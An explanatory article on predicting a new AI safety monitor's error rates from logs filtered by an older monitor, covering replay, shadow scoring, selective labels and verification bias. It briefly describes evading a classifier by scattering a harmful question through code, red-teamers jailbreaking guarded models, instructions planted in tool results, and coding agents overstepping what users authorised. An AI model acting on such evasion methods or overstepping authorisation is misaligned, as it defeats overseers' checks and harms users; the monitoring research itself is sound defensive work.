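# Predicting a new AI safety monitor's error rates from the old monitor's logs

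## What a safety monitor decides and what its log records

A safety monitor is a model or rule that reads an interaction with an AI system and gives it a risk score or a verdict. Companies place monitors between users and chatbots, and between AI agents (language models that carry out a task by calling software tools) and their tools. Monitors are meant to catch things such as requests for weapons advice, leaks of private data and destructive commands before they do damage.

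*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement of a safety monitor at the AI company Anthropic. The earlier monitor had refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, and attackers could evade it by scattering the pieces of a harmful question through a block of computer code. Before making a switch like this, a developer wants to know how often the new monitor will flag harmless activity and how often it will miss harmful activity. A live trial would measure both rates, but slowly, and it would expose real users to the mistakes. The developer usually has a large log of past interactions, but the old monitor decided which of them went ahead. When can such a log still predict the new monitor's error rates?

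### Score, verdict and action

Most monitors give each case a numerical score, then reach a verdict by flagging every case that scores at or above a threshold. A gate is the rule that turns the monitor's output into an action, such as allowing the interaction, refusing it or asking a person. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) separates the threshold test from the gate, which can use an agent's earlier actions as well as the score. A monitor whose verdict can block the interaction is a guardrail.

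Some commercial products only return a score and don't block anything themselves. Amazon Web Services' *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes one such check, which scores content between 0 and 1. The customer picks the threshold and writes the code that blocks the content, lets it through, retries or sends the case to a human reviewer. Two customers with identical scores can therefore have quite different logs.

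Other systems use several scores in sequence. In the monitor that Cunningham and colleagues built, a linear probe (a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity) scores every exchange while the model is still writing. If that score passes a first threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. Only the combined score can lead to a refusal. During a month on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges while the whole system flagged 0.05%, so an analyst who mistook escalations for flags would overstate the flag rate by a factor of about a hundred.

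A monitor's action can be completely independent of its verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with a language model judging each conversation. The judge wrote a note describing a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. The gate passed all 220 because its programmers had connected it only to crashes, hangs and a few hard-coded checks, not to the judge's scores. It is also common to record a verdict without having any gate act on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that records the finding and leaves the content unchanged. A log is therefore most useful if it records the score, the threshold in force at the time and the action as separate entries.

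The log should also hold whatever the monitor read, which is often less than the whole interaction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding-agent monitor that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. A replacement monitor might well read some of what the old one did not see.

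### A million logged requests

Suppose a chatbot's log holds 1,000,000 requests and, for now, that every request has a label, meaning a judgement of harmful or harmless that we treat as true for evaluation. Together, the old monitor and the proposed new one divide the log into four groups. The figures are invented.

| Group | Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both monitors block | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
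| Only the old monitor blocks | 4,000 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Only the new monitor blocks | 3,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Neither monitor blocks | 987,000 | 1,000 | 986,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 995,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a monitor does not flag. The new monitor misses the 400 harmful requests that only the old one blocks and the 1,000 that neither blocks, which is 1,400 of 5,000, or 28%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a monitor flags. The new monitor flags 3,000 plus 2,400 harmless requests, which is 5,400 of 995,000, or about 0.54%. The old monitor has 1,600 misses (32%) and 6,600 false positives (0.66%). The new monitor has the lower rate of both errors, so the developer ought to switch.

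Improvements on both counts at once are not the rule. Moving a threshold normally buys a lower rate of one error with a higher rate of the other, and so does adding a second opinion. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent begins with a fast filter whose false-positive rate was 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls, and whose miss rate was 6.6% on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what the user had authorised. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. With it, false positives fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (With only 52 cases, a single action moves the miss rate by almost two percentage points.)

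Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. The new monitor's precision is 3,600 of 9,000, or 40%, even though its false-positive rate is only half a percent. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so flagging even that small fraction of them produces more false alarms than correct flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one item in a thousand violates the rules and the labelling model catches 90% of violations. In that case, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false alarms.

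### Why the flag rate settles neither error rate

The quantity that is easiest to read off a log is the flag rate, the share of all cases that a monitor flags, whether rightly or wrongly. In the example it is 1.0% for the old monitor and 0.9% for the new. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the standard identity that ties it to the error rates. In the terms used here:

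flag rate = (1 − miss rate) × harmful share + false-positive rate × (1 − harmful share)

With the new monitor's numbers, the flag rate is 0.72 × 0.005 + 0.0054 × 0.995, or about 0.009. An analyst who has only this rate has one equation with three unknowns. Even knowing that exactly 5,000 requests are harmful would not help much in estimating the miss rate. If the 9,000 flags include all 5,000 harmful requests, the miss rate is zero and the false-positive rate is 0.40%. If they include none, the miss rate is 100% and the false-positive rate is 0.90%.

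If harm is rare, a low flag rate limits the false-positive rate, since a monitor cannot wrongly flag more cases than it flags. A low flag rate does not limit misses, however. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on production traffic is thus decent evidence that their monitor seldom flags harmless users, on the plausible assumption that nearly all users are harmless. To look for misses, they hired people to attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours.

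Published claims about monitors sometimes overlook the difference between how often a monitor flags something and how often it is right. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a denial by the monitor, and calls this evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. A monitor that blocked only harmless commands could produce the same 10%. A flag rate of zero does not show that there was nothing to flag, either. Zhang and colleagues report a batch of 100 conversations in which the gate flagged none and human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In an earlier batch of 381, the gate failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had hung.

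### What the log leaves out

The analyst in the example does not see the table above, only a log recording that the old monitor blocked 10,000 requests and released 990,000. If the log also includes the text of the requests, the analyst can replay them, which means running the new monitor on the stored inputs with no new interaction, and so learn the size of all four groups. Replay often takes only computing time, so the new monitor's verdicts are usually not the missing information.

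According to Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, replaying old data shows how a changed system would have performed only if the analyst knows every link in the causal chain from the change to the measured result. For a flag rate, the chain runs from the stored input through the new monitor and its threshold to the verdict, and the analyst has all of it. For an error rate, the chain also includes a judgement of harm. For the effect of switching monitors, it extends further, to what users and agents do after a block.

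When the old monitor blocked a request, the model gave no answer, so there may be no outcome from which to judge harm. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for labels that exist only for cases an earlier decision let through. With enough careful grading, the analyst could find the 600 harmful requests that only the new monitor blocks and the 1,000 that neither monitor blocks. The numbers of harmful requests that both block (3,000) and that only the old monitor blocks (400) remain unknown to the analyst. The new monitor's miss rate depends on both numbers, because it catches the 3,000 and misses the 400. Its false-positive rate depends on how many of the 6,000 requests that both monitors block were harmless. The analyst therefore cannot calculate the true miss rate of 28% or the true false-positive rate of 0.54%, even with the new monitor's verdict on all one million requests.

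The old logs are also less useful when a block changes what the agent does next. *SafeMCP* (2026) scores stop-only guardrails on recorded runs, which works because such a guardrail can only cut the same run short. Anthropic's coding agent instead receives each denial with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path, and a human takes over only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If the new monitor would deny the seventh step of a run that the old monitor let pass, the log from the eighth step onward describes a run that would not have taken place under the new monitor. If the old monitor stopped the agent where the new one would not, the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next. Ray shows that when a gate's blocks change what an agent later proposes, scores on runs recorded without the gate may not determine the rates of harm and wrongful blocking that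 the gate would produce.

A monitor's error rate also depends on the traffic it screens, and can vary widely when that traffic changes. The same classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard collection of exam questions and 26.05% of those in a harder one, though all the questions were harmless. Anthropic's two-stage monitor missed 17% of the real cases of overstepping but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. An outside firm's invented attacks later gave a miss rate of 7%, and Anthropic warned readers not to take that figure for the miss rate on real traffic. A log records real traffic, but that traffic is older and comes from people who were dealing with the old monitor, and attackers react to a new one. Bottou and colleagues excluded such reactions from their question when they wrote about advertisements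 on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They asked how the system would have performed with a different model "without incurring user or advertiser reactions".

Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how another would perform. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, describes the usual data as a list of contexts, actions and outcomes. For a monitor, these would be the request, the decision to allow or block it, and whether harm followed. The main method weights each logged case according to how likely the old rule was to produce it. It goes back to survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 how to correct for people's unequal chances of entering a sample, and it became common in recommendation and advertising. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation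 of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used logs from Yahoo's front page that recorded the user, the article shown and whether the user clicked, but not how the user would have responded to other articles. In advertising, *Beyond IPS* (2026) compares candidate rules for ranking ads, assuming that each can be replayed on logged contexts and that the reward from showing a given ad in a given context stays the same. Monitoring is closely analogous, but Li and colleagues' proof that their estimates are unbiased assumes that the site picked each article at random, and few developers would be willing to randomly release requests that their monitor had flagged as dangerous.

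## Running the new monitor on stored interactions

To estimate the new monitor's error rates, the analyst first needs its verdicts on the logged cases, which come from replay. The analyst restores the exact input the new monitor would have read at the time, runs one fixed version of the monitor on it, stores the score and verdict, and sorts the cases by whether the two monitors agree. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which replaying a changed gate is exact. The analyst must know both the old and new rules, each rule must always return the same output for the same input, and the log must contain that input. A rule that uses random numbers also qualifies if the log contains the seed used to generate them.

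A fixed version means the same model, prompt, threshold and software settings throughout. Storing the scores lets the analyst try other thresholds later without another run, but two-stage systems need some care. In the one Cunningham and colleagues built, the larger classifier scores only what the probe escalates, so an analyst who may later want a lower escalation threshold also has to run the classifier on cases below the current one.

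In the invented example of one million requests, the monitors disagree on 7,000. Only these affect which monitor makes fewer errors, because when the monitors agree, they are either both right or both wrong. The new monitor catches 600 harmful requests that the old one released, and releases 400 that the old one caught, so it has 200 fewer misses, whatever the other 993,000 requests contain. It also releases 3,600 harmless requests that the old one blocked, and blocks 2,400 that the old one released, so it has 1,200 fewer false positives. Somebody still has to judge whether each of the 7,000 requests is harmful, and the log may not hold enough information to judge the 4,000 that the old monitor blocked.

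### Restoring the input

Replay fails most simply when the stored text differs from what the monitor would have read. If the logging software masks card numbers, a monitor that looks for leaked card numbers will find none. Shortened text can also produce flags that the full text would not. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes an automated observer that checks the output of an AI agent system for errors disguised as plausible content. Its language model read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document. That excerpt ended mid-word, so the model reported that the document was truncated. Wu's software now marks every such cut and notifies the model.

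For agents, the monitor's input can include facts that appear nowhere in the conversation. The prompt of Anthropic's coding-agent monitor includes customers' lists of what they trust, what they want blocked and what they exempt, so a faithful replay needs the settings that were in force at the time. Anthropic has since given this monitor two more inputs: the uncommitted changes in a code repository before a command that could discard them, and whether the destination of an upload is public or private. A log of only messages and tool calls contains neither, and looking them up afterwards is risky because a repository that was private in March may be public by June. Anthropic also runs a separate probe that scans tool results for planted instructions, which can't be replayed on a log that omits those results.

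The replay should also include only the cases that the monitor would receive in deployment. Anthropic lets its coding agent read files and edit the user's project without calling the monitor. Adding those actions to a replay would enlarge the denominator and probably make the flag rate look lower than it is.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a recording system designed to let researchers apply new rules later without rerunning the agent. It records intercepted shell commands, including their arguments and working directories, as well as the agent's own event stream and snapshots of its environment. Two sources are safer than one because no later verdict can account for an action that was never recorded. A log can also contain events that never happened. Wu discovered that the observer's automated tests had written about three invented failures a day into the production history for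 roughly two months.

### Activations and unstable verdicts

A monitor that reads the protected model's activations needs data that few developers store. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, or about 188,000 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an average response length of 607 tokens in a sample of traffic, and a response of that length would produce about 114 million numbers. Developers can instead recompute the activations by running the stored text through the protected model again. When Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes, they found that moving saved activations in and out of storage took far more time than recomputing them.

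Recomputing activations requires the version of the protected model that produced the stored interactions, because an update can change the activations even if the probe that reads them stays the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests frozen probes under twelve kinds of routine update, including compression and light retraining.

Even with the right version, small rounding differences can alter a verdict. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models and compared their verdicts when the computer used a different numerical precision or processed a different number of texts at once. When both runs read the same prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When the model wrote its continuation afresh and the two runs produced different words, 12.9% changed. The analyst should therefore feed the stored response back in and never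 let the model write a new one. (Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam messages, so the percentages may not carry over to safety monitors.)

Monitors that are language models can vary more. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four language-model judges ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. On one benchmark, the steadiest judge changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, and the least steady changed 5–10%. Those judges were comparing the quality of two answers, not detecting harm. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) used a judge that labelled responses for safety, which is closer to what a guardrail does. The judge gave mixed labels to exact copies of the same response for 1 of 643 prompts with one model and 9 of 154 with another, but its randomness setting was not at zero.

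If verdicts are random, a single replay still gives a fair estimate of the flag rate, because the live monitor would raise random flags too. Randomness affects the sorting of requests more. If 0.1% of verdicts flipped in the example, about 990 of the 987,000 requests that neither monitor blocks would move into the group of 3,000 that only the new monitor blocks. About a quarter of the requests an analyst graded in that group would then be there by chance. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. For a large log, repeating the runs on a random sample of cases would be enough to measure the effect.

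### Responses that the old monitor cut off

Many monitors score a response while the model is still writing it, and stop it as soon as a score passes the threshold. The log then ends where the old monitor stopped the response. If the new monitor flags any of the stored text, the analyst knows its verdict, because it would have stopped the response there. If it flags nothing, the analyst can't tell whether it would have flagged the part that the model never wrote. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out, in discussing monitors of this kind, that the opening of a response is often ambiguous.

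Suppose the 4,000 cases in the example that only the old monitor blocked were all responses cut short, and the new monitor flagged none of the stored parts. The new monitor might have flagged all of the missing parts or none of them, so its flag rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.3%.

A complete response causes no such trouble, because the analyst can simulate an earlier stop. The team that wrote *Constitutional Classifiers* did this with 10,000 full responses to adversarial test prompts. They cut each response that the output monitor blocked at the token where its score first passed the threshold, then checked whether the part a user would have seen was already harmful. It was in 117 cases. Zhao and colleagues accordingly advise developers to log under the most permissive gate that is safe and to replay stricter ones, since a strict gate's log cannot settle what a looser gate would have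 done. (They prove this for whole agent runs.)

The replay also has to imitate the streaming. *SentGuard* (2026) tests a monitor on the first sentence of a response, then on the first two, and so on to the end, and counts a safe response as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any point. An analyst who replays only finished responses will tend to underestimate the flag rate, because the monitor gets one chance to raise a false alarm on each response instead of the many it would get in the live system.

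### Scoring live traffic without acting

In shadow deployment, the new monitor scores live traffic while the old monitor still makes every decision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts this with an A/B test, in which the new system controls what happens to a fraction of users. Shadow deployment mostly avoids the problem of restoring inputs, because the new monitor reads the full text, the customer's settings and the activations as they occur. But it is slower than replay and covers only the versions the developer installed in advance, whereas an analyst can replay any number of candidates on the same month of traffic. It also doesn't help with cut-off responses or missing labels, because the old monitor still decides what goes ahead.

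A shadow phase also doesn't test whether the new monitor can block anything. On the day Wu let the observer's verdicts affect quality scores, the software recorded them too late to change any score, though its reports showed them as counting. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers*, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the monitor had flagged a response. The logged verdicts would have looked normal in both cases.

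### A month of shadow scoring at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The 0.05% flag rate and the 5.5% escalation rate come from that month. Their paper calls the 0.05% "the proportion of queries refused", but a monitor in shadow mode doesn't refuse queries, so the figure is the proportion it would have refused.

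The table compares this system with three earlier ones, whose rates come from actual refusals in the first week after each went live. It also gives the results of paid testers who tried to defeat each system. A serious failure is a method that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Production traffic refused or flagged | Testers' queries | Serious failures found |
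|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate monitors for requests and responses | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One monitor reading both together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Final system, with probe (in shadow) | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

For the three earlier systems, the team set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. (In the two-stage version, this rate applied to the second stage on its own.) On real traffic, the systems flagged between about a third and three quarters of that rate. WildChat was therefore a rather poor guide to how often these monitors would flag Anthropic's own users, and a developer with a log of its own traffic can make a better estimate.

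Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents the 0.05% as the share of harmless queries that the final system refuses, and calculates that this is 87% lower than the first system's figure. Treating the 0.05% flag rate as a false-positive rate assumes that practically none of the flagged queries were harmful. Neither the summary nor the paper reports labels that would confirm this. If the assumption is wrong, it overstates the false-positive rate, which would be about 0.025% if half of the flagged queries were harmful.

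The 87% drop is harder to defend. It compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which ran the original system on 5,000 sampled conversations and found about 19 more refusals than without it. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the earlier design. The drop from that rate is about a third, and two of the systems in between had lower rates than the final one. The four rates also come from different periods, and the systems did not all guard the same model. Replaying all four systems on the same month of stored interactions would have removed those differences.

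No similar assumption gives a miss rate, and harmful queries are probably so rare among the 99.95% of queries the monitor did not flag that graders could read thousands without finding one. The team therefore relied on its paid testers. Besides the live testing, it ran candidate monitors on about 7,000 stored exchanges from testers whose work it had kept out of training. The best probe missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of these exchanges.

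Such data does reveal misses, but for a population quite unlike ordinary users. The live results are also sparse. One serious failure in 198,000 queries is the lowest rate of the four, at 0.005 per thousand. But even if we treat the queries as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate found for any earlier system.

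### Twenty-six quiet days

Wu's observer looks for faulty content rather than misuse, but Wu faced the same decision about when to let a new monitor act. In the first shadow run, a rule against repeated filler text wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. This false positive would have recurred every day, but Wu corrected the rule the same day. The observer flagged nothing in the next 26 days of shadow operation, from 30 June to 25 July 2026.

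Those 26 days put a limit on false alarms. If the corrected observer raised one on more than about 11% of days, a silence that long would occur less than one time in twenty. The 26 days put no limit on misses, because nobody knows how many faults there were to catch. If there were none, an observer that catches every fault and one that catches nothing would have left identical logs. Wu acknowledges this. The observer also flagged nothing in the first 12 recorded days after the switch, so Wu reports its precision in live use as undefined rather than perfect.

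Cases whose answers Wu already knew give better evidence on misses. The observer's fixed rules caught all six past failures Wu had designed them for, but none of four faulty outputs of a new kind. The observer also missed errors in later live use. It flagged nothing in the 56 daily records between 9 August and 5 October, yet on 18 August Wu read one of the system's nightly summaries and found two false credibility labels that none of the observer's rules could detect.

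## Missing labels where the old monitor blocked

In the example of one million requests, replay supplies the new monitor's verdicts on the 10,000 that the old monitor blocked, but not their labels. Error rates calculated by labeling only the 990,000 released requests can be badly wrong, in a direction that depends on how similar the two monitors are.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined the term "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Anyone testing an algorithm that predicts failures to return therefore has outcomes only for released defendants, whom judges do not choose at random. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) list other fields with the same problem in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*,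 including hiring, tax auditing and wildlife protection.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted software to help decide on very small loans. When the software rejected an applicant whom the loan officers had approved, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. It had no repayment records for applicants whom the software approved but the officers had rejected. Similarly, the analyst has no outcomes for the 4,000 requests that only the old monitor blocks, though letting the harmless ones through is much of the reason for switching.

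### Error rates from released requests alone

The released requests include 1,600 harmful and 988,400 harmless ones. The new monitor flags 600 of the harmful requests, so its miss rate appears to be 62.5% (1,000 of 1,600), but its true miss rate is 28%. It also flags 2,400 of the harmless requests, so its false-positive rate appears to be 0.24%, but the true rate is 0.54%.

The miss rate estimated from released requests is too high because the two monitors tend to catch the same things. The new monitor catches 88% of the harmful requests that the old one blocked (3,000 of 3,400) but only 38% of those it released, because the old monitor had already removed the blatant cases. The estimated false-positive rate is too low for much the same reason. Both monitors flag some of the same harmless requests. The estimate leaves out the 6,600 harmless requests that the old monitor blocked, and the new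 monitor would flag 45% of them.

Monitors do not have to overlap like this. If the new monitor caught the same share of harmful requests on both sides of the old monitor's decision, the released requests would give the right miss rate. If it specialised in what the old monitor overlooked, the error would run the other way. Suppose a second candidate catches 1,200 of the 1,600 harmful requests that got through, but only 1,000 of the 3,400 that the old monitor blocked. On released requests it misses 25%, far better than the first candidate's 62.5%. Its true miss rate is 56%, twice the first candidate's. A developer who chose between them on released requests would pick the one that lets through twice as much harm. (The second candidate would be an excellent addition to the old monitor, since the pair would miss only 400 of the 5,000. Released requests are the right test for a monitor that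 will work behind the old one, and the wrong test for its replacement.)

If every flag led to a block, the released requests can't be used to measure the old monitor's accuracy. It flagged none of them, so on these requests it will always appear to miss all harm and raise no false alarms. A replacement will appear to miss less harm if it catches even one harmful request among them, and to raise more false alarms if it flags even one harmless request.

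One way to fill in the missing labels is to count everything the old monitor blocked as harmful. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes a more careful version for training predictive models, which accepts experts' decisions as labels where they almost always reach the same decision about a type of case. The paper tests this on referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The method made no difference to overall performance on the real records. It helped on partly artificial data, but there the experiment had set the outcome to "no harm" for the calls that workers consistently dismissed, which guaranteed that the workers were right about those calls.

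A developer considering replacing a monitor has little reason to assume that the old monitor's judgement is right. In the example, only 3,400 of its 10,000 blocks were correct. The table gives the error rates under each treatment of the blocked requests.

| Treatment of blocked requests | New monitor misses | Old monitor misses | New monitor's false positives | Old monitor's false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
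| True labels | 28% | 32% | 0.54% | 0.66% |
| Left out | 62.5% | 100% | 0.24% | 0% |
| All counted as harmful | 43% | 14% | 0.24% | 0% |

If we count everything the old monitor blocked as harmful, the old monitor looks better than the new one on both error rates, although it is actually worse on both. Each time the new monitor would correct one of the old monitor's 3,600 avoidable false alarms, we count a miss against the new monitor.

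### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem, which they call verification bias, for decades. A screening test is cheap, but the procedure that confirms whether a patient is ill, such as a biopsy, may be painful or risky, so doctors mostly perform it on patients with abnormal screening results. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

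Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan seems to miss 9% of cancers (5 of 55) and to raise false alarms for 42% of healthy patients (25 of 60).

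The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that patients with the same scan result have the same cancer rate whether or not they had a biopsy. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, so the analyst estimates that about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans had it. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, so the estimate for all 400 patients with normal scans is 50. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan had looked sensitive but prone to false alarms. After the correction, it misses 50 of 117 cancers, or 43%, and its false-positive rate drops to 9%.

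The clinic's data and the monitor log are biased in opposite directions. The clinic mainly checks cases its test flagged, so it finds too few of the test's misses. The chatbot's log has outcomes only for cases the old monitor did not flag, so if a new monitor flags similar cases, its miss rate looks higher than it is.

The correction scales up the verified cases for each test result, so it needs some for both. The clinic had 40 biopsies from patients with normal scans, but a monitor that always blocks what it flags leaves no outcomes for flagged cases. Blocks that a human reviewer overturned would supply a few, but the reviewer had reasons for overturning those and not others. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, warn that the correction fails when unrecorded information influenced who was checked, and that the data can't be used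 to tell whether this happened. Releasing some blocked cases at random would remove that doubt but let some harm through.

### When the log favours the challenger

So far each monitor has had one threshold. Adjusting the threshold changes the two error rates, and analysts plot the resulting pairs as an ROC curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and one that scores cases at random has an AUC of 0.5.

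Cook (2017), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, examined how AUC changes when one classifier has chosen the cases used to test another. In an example with real data, a classifier used chemical measurements to predict which white wines experts would rate as good. Its AUC on all 1,665 test wines was 0.83. Cook then supposed that the experts had tasted only the half that the classifier ranked highest. On those wines, the same classifier's AUC was 0.60, because selection had removed the low scores and the remaining scores were too similar to separate good wines from bad ones as well.

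Cook proves that this always lowers a classifier's curve on data it selected itself, provided that its scores and the underlying tendency to be a positive case jointly follow a normal distribution. The wine experts keep the highest scores and a monitor's log keeps the lowest, but the proof still applies because reversing the sign of every score turns one situation into the other. The old monitor will therefore look worse on its own log than it is.

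A comparison on released cases overstates the AUC of a challenger that works quite differently from the incumbent, and can understate the AUC of one that resembles a good incumbent. Cook simulated a challenger with a true AUC of 0.83 and tested it on the half of cases that an equally accurate selector had ranked highest. The challenger's measured AUC was 0.936 when the two sets of scores were uncorrelated and 0.80 when their correlation was 0.5. With the same 0.5 correlation but a selector that had no predictive power, it was 0.863. The size of the effect in a monitor log could be very different, since the old monitor in the example removed 1% of all requests, rather than half, but 68% of the harmful ones.

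Cook fits the assumed normal distribution to the data and draws the curve it implies. This remedy brought the wine classifier back to 0.81, and it recovered the true AUC almost exactly in the simulations that recorded the selector's score. But the simulated data followed the assumed distribution. In a monitor log, the fitted curve would have to extend past the old monitor's threshold into a region with no labels, where a wrong guess about its shape would go unnoticed.

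### Which measures each kind of selection distorts

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested a wider range of measures. They simulated 10,000 patients at a time. Two recorded features set each patient's chance of a positive outcome, and the model always predicted this chance correctly. They then hid some labels according to five rules. The table converts their results into error rates. Calibration means that, for example, about 30% of the cases to which the model gives a 30% risk are positive.

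| Cases whose labels remain | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Precision | AUC | Apparent calibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All | 25% | 25% | 75% | 0.84 | Correct |
| A random half | 25% | 25% | 75% | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases | 37% | 37% | 63% | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly easy cases | 15% | 15% | 85% | 0.91 | Correct |
| All negative cases, half of the positive | 25% | 25% | 61% | 0.84 | Model seems to overstate risk |
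| All positive cases, half of the negative | 25% | 25% | 86% | 0.84 | Model seems to understate risk |

Selection distorts both error rates when it depends on how hard a case is, but not when it depends only on the true label, because each rate is calculated from only harmful or only harmless cases. Selection by label still changes the proportion of harmful cases, which affects precision and calibration. In the simulation, where each case's chance of selection was known exactly, using those chances to weight the remaining cases restored the true values under every selection rule.

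A log filtered by an automated monitor combines two of these rules. The harmful requests that remain are mostly hard cases and the harmless ones are mostly easy, so the two error rates are wrong in opposite directions. If a person made the final decision, it may also have depended on something nobody recorded. Balachandar and colleagues give the example of a doctor who orders a test because the patient looks ill. Selection then depends partly on the true label, even among requests that look identical in the log.

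Calibration measured only on released requests can be wrong even when an automated monitor did the selecting. It stayed correct in the table's simulation because the model's prediction already reflected everything that affected both the selection and the outcome, but a new monitor's score will rarely reflect all of the old monitor's evidence. Among the requests that the new monitor flags in the million-request example, 20% of those the old monitor released are harmful, compared with 50% of those it blocked. Precision measured on the released requests is therefore 20%, half the true 40%.

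Corbin and colleagues also tested three models trained on hospital records to predict the results of common laboratory tests. Each model would advise doctors against a test if its result was nearly certain. In a simulated deployment, that advice removed the labels of the cases the models predicted best, which made their AUC appear up to 20% lower than it was. A hospital that saw the lower figure might have scrapped a system that was working as planned. The same could happen to a new safety monitor after the switch, when its developers check its accuracy on a log that it has filtered.

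### Three kinds of missing label

How much an analyst can recover depends on whether the label describes the request, the model's response or a real-world consequence.

Request labels suit monitors that screen users' messages for weapons questions, card numbers or attempts to manipulate the model. They also suit monitors like the one on Anthropic's coding agent, which judges commands the agent has written but not yet run. The text remains available after a block, so a reviewer can add the missing label later by deciding whether the user was asking for something forbidden, or whether the command went beyond what the user had authorised.

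Even so, a reviewer cannot know what would have happened without the block. The model might have refused the request anyway. The user might have been a toxicologist, or someone who needed only one more answer to complete a weapon. A deletion command that looks reckless might have removed only worthless files. Developers can therefore use request labels to measure how well the monitor recognises forbidden requests, but not how much harm it prevents.

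Response labels are the natural choice for monitors that read the model's output, or that read the request and response together, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. If the old monitor blocked the request, the developer can generate the missing response by running the stored request through the protected model with the monitor off, then send the output to a grader instead of the user. If the old monitor cut a response short, the model can continue it from the last stored word. The developer can also run the new monitor on these responses to get its missing verdicts.

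Because the model chooses its words partly at random, one generated response shows only what it might have written, so it is better to generate several. If three of ten responses to a request are harmful, the request can count as 0.3 of a harmful case. At 600 tokens a response, ten responses to each of the 10,000 blocked requests come to 60 million tokens, about a tenth of what the model would have written for the released ones. The developer needs the model version and instructions that were in use at the time, since a newer model may refuse more often. The output also needs secure storage, because some of it will be the harmful material the monitor is meant to block. The method can produce only the next response, not the user's reply or the result of a tool that would have acted on a real account.

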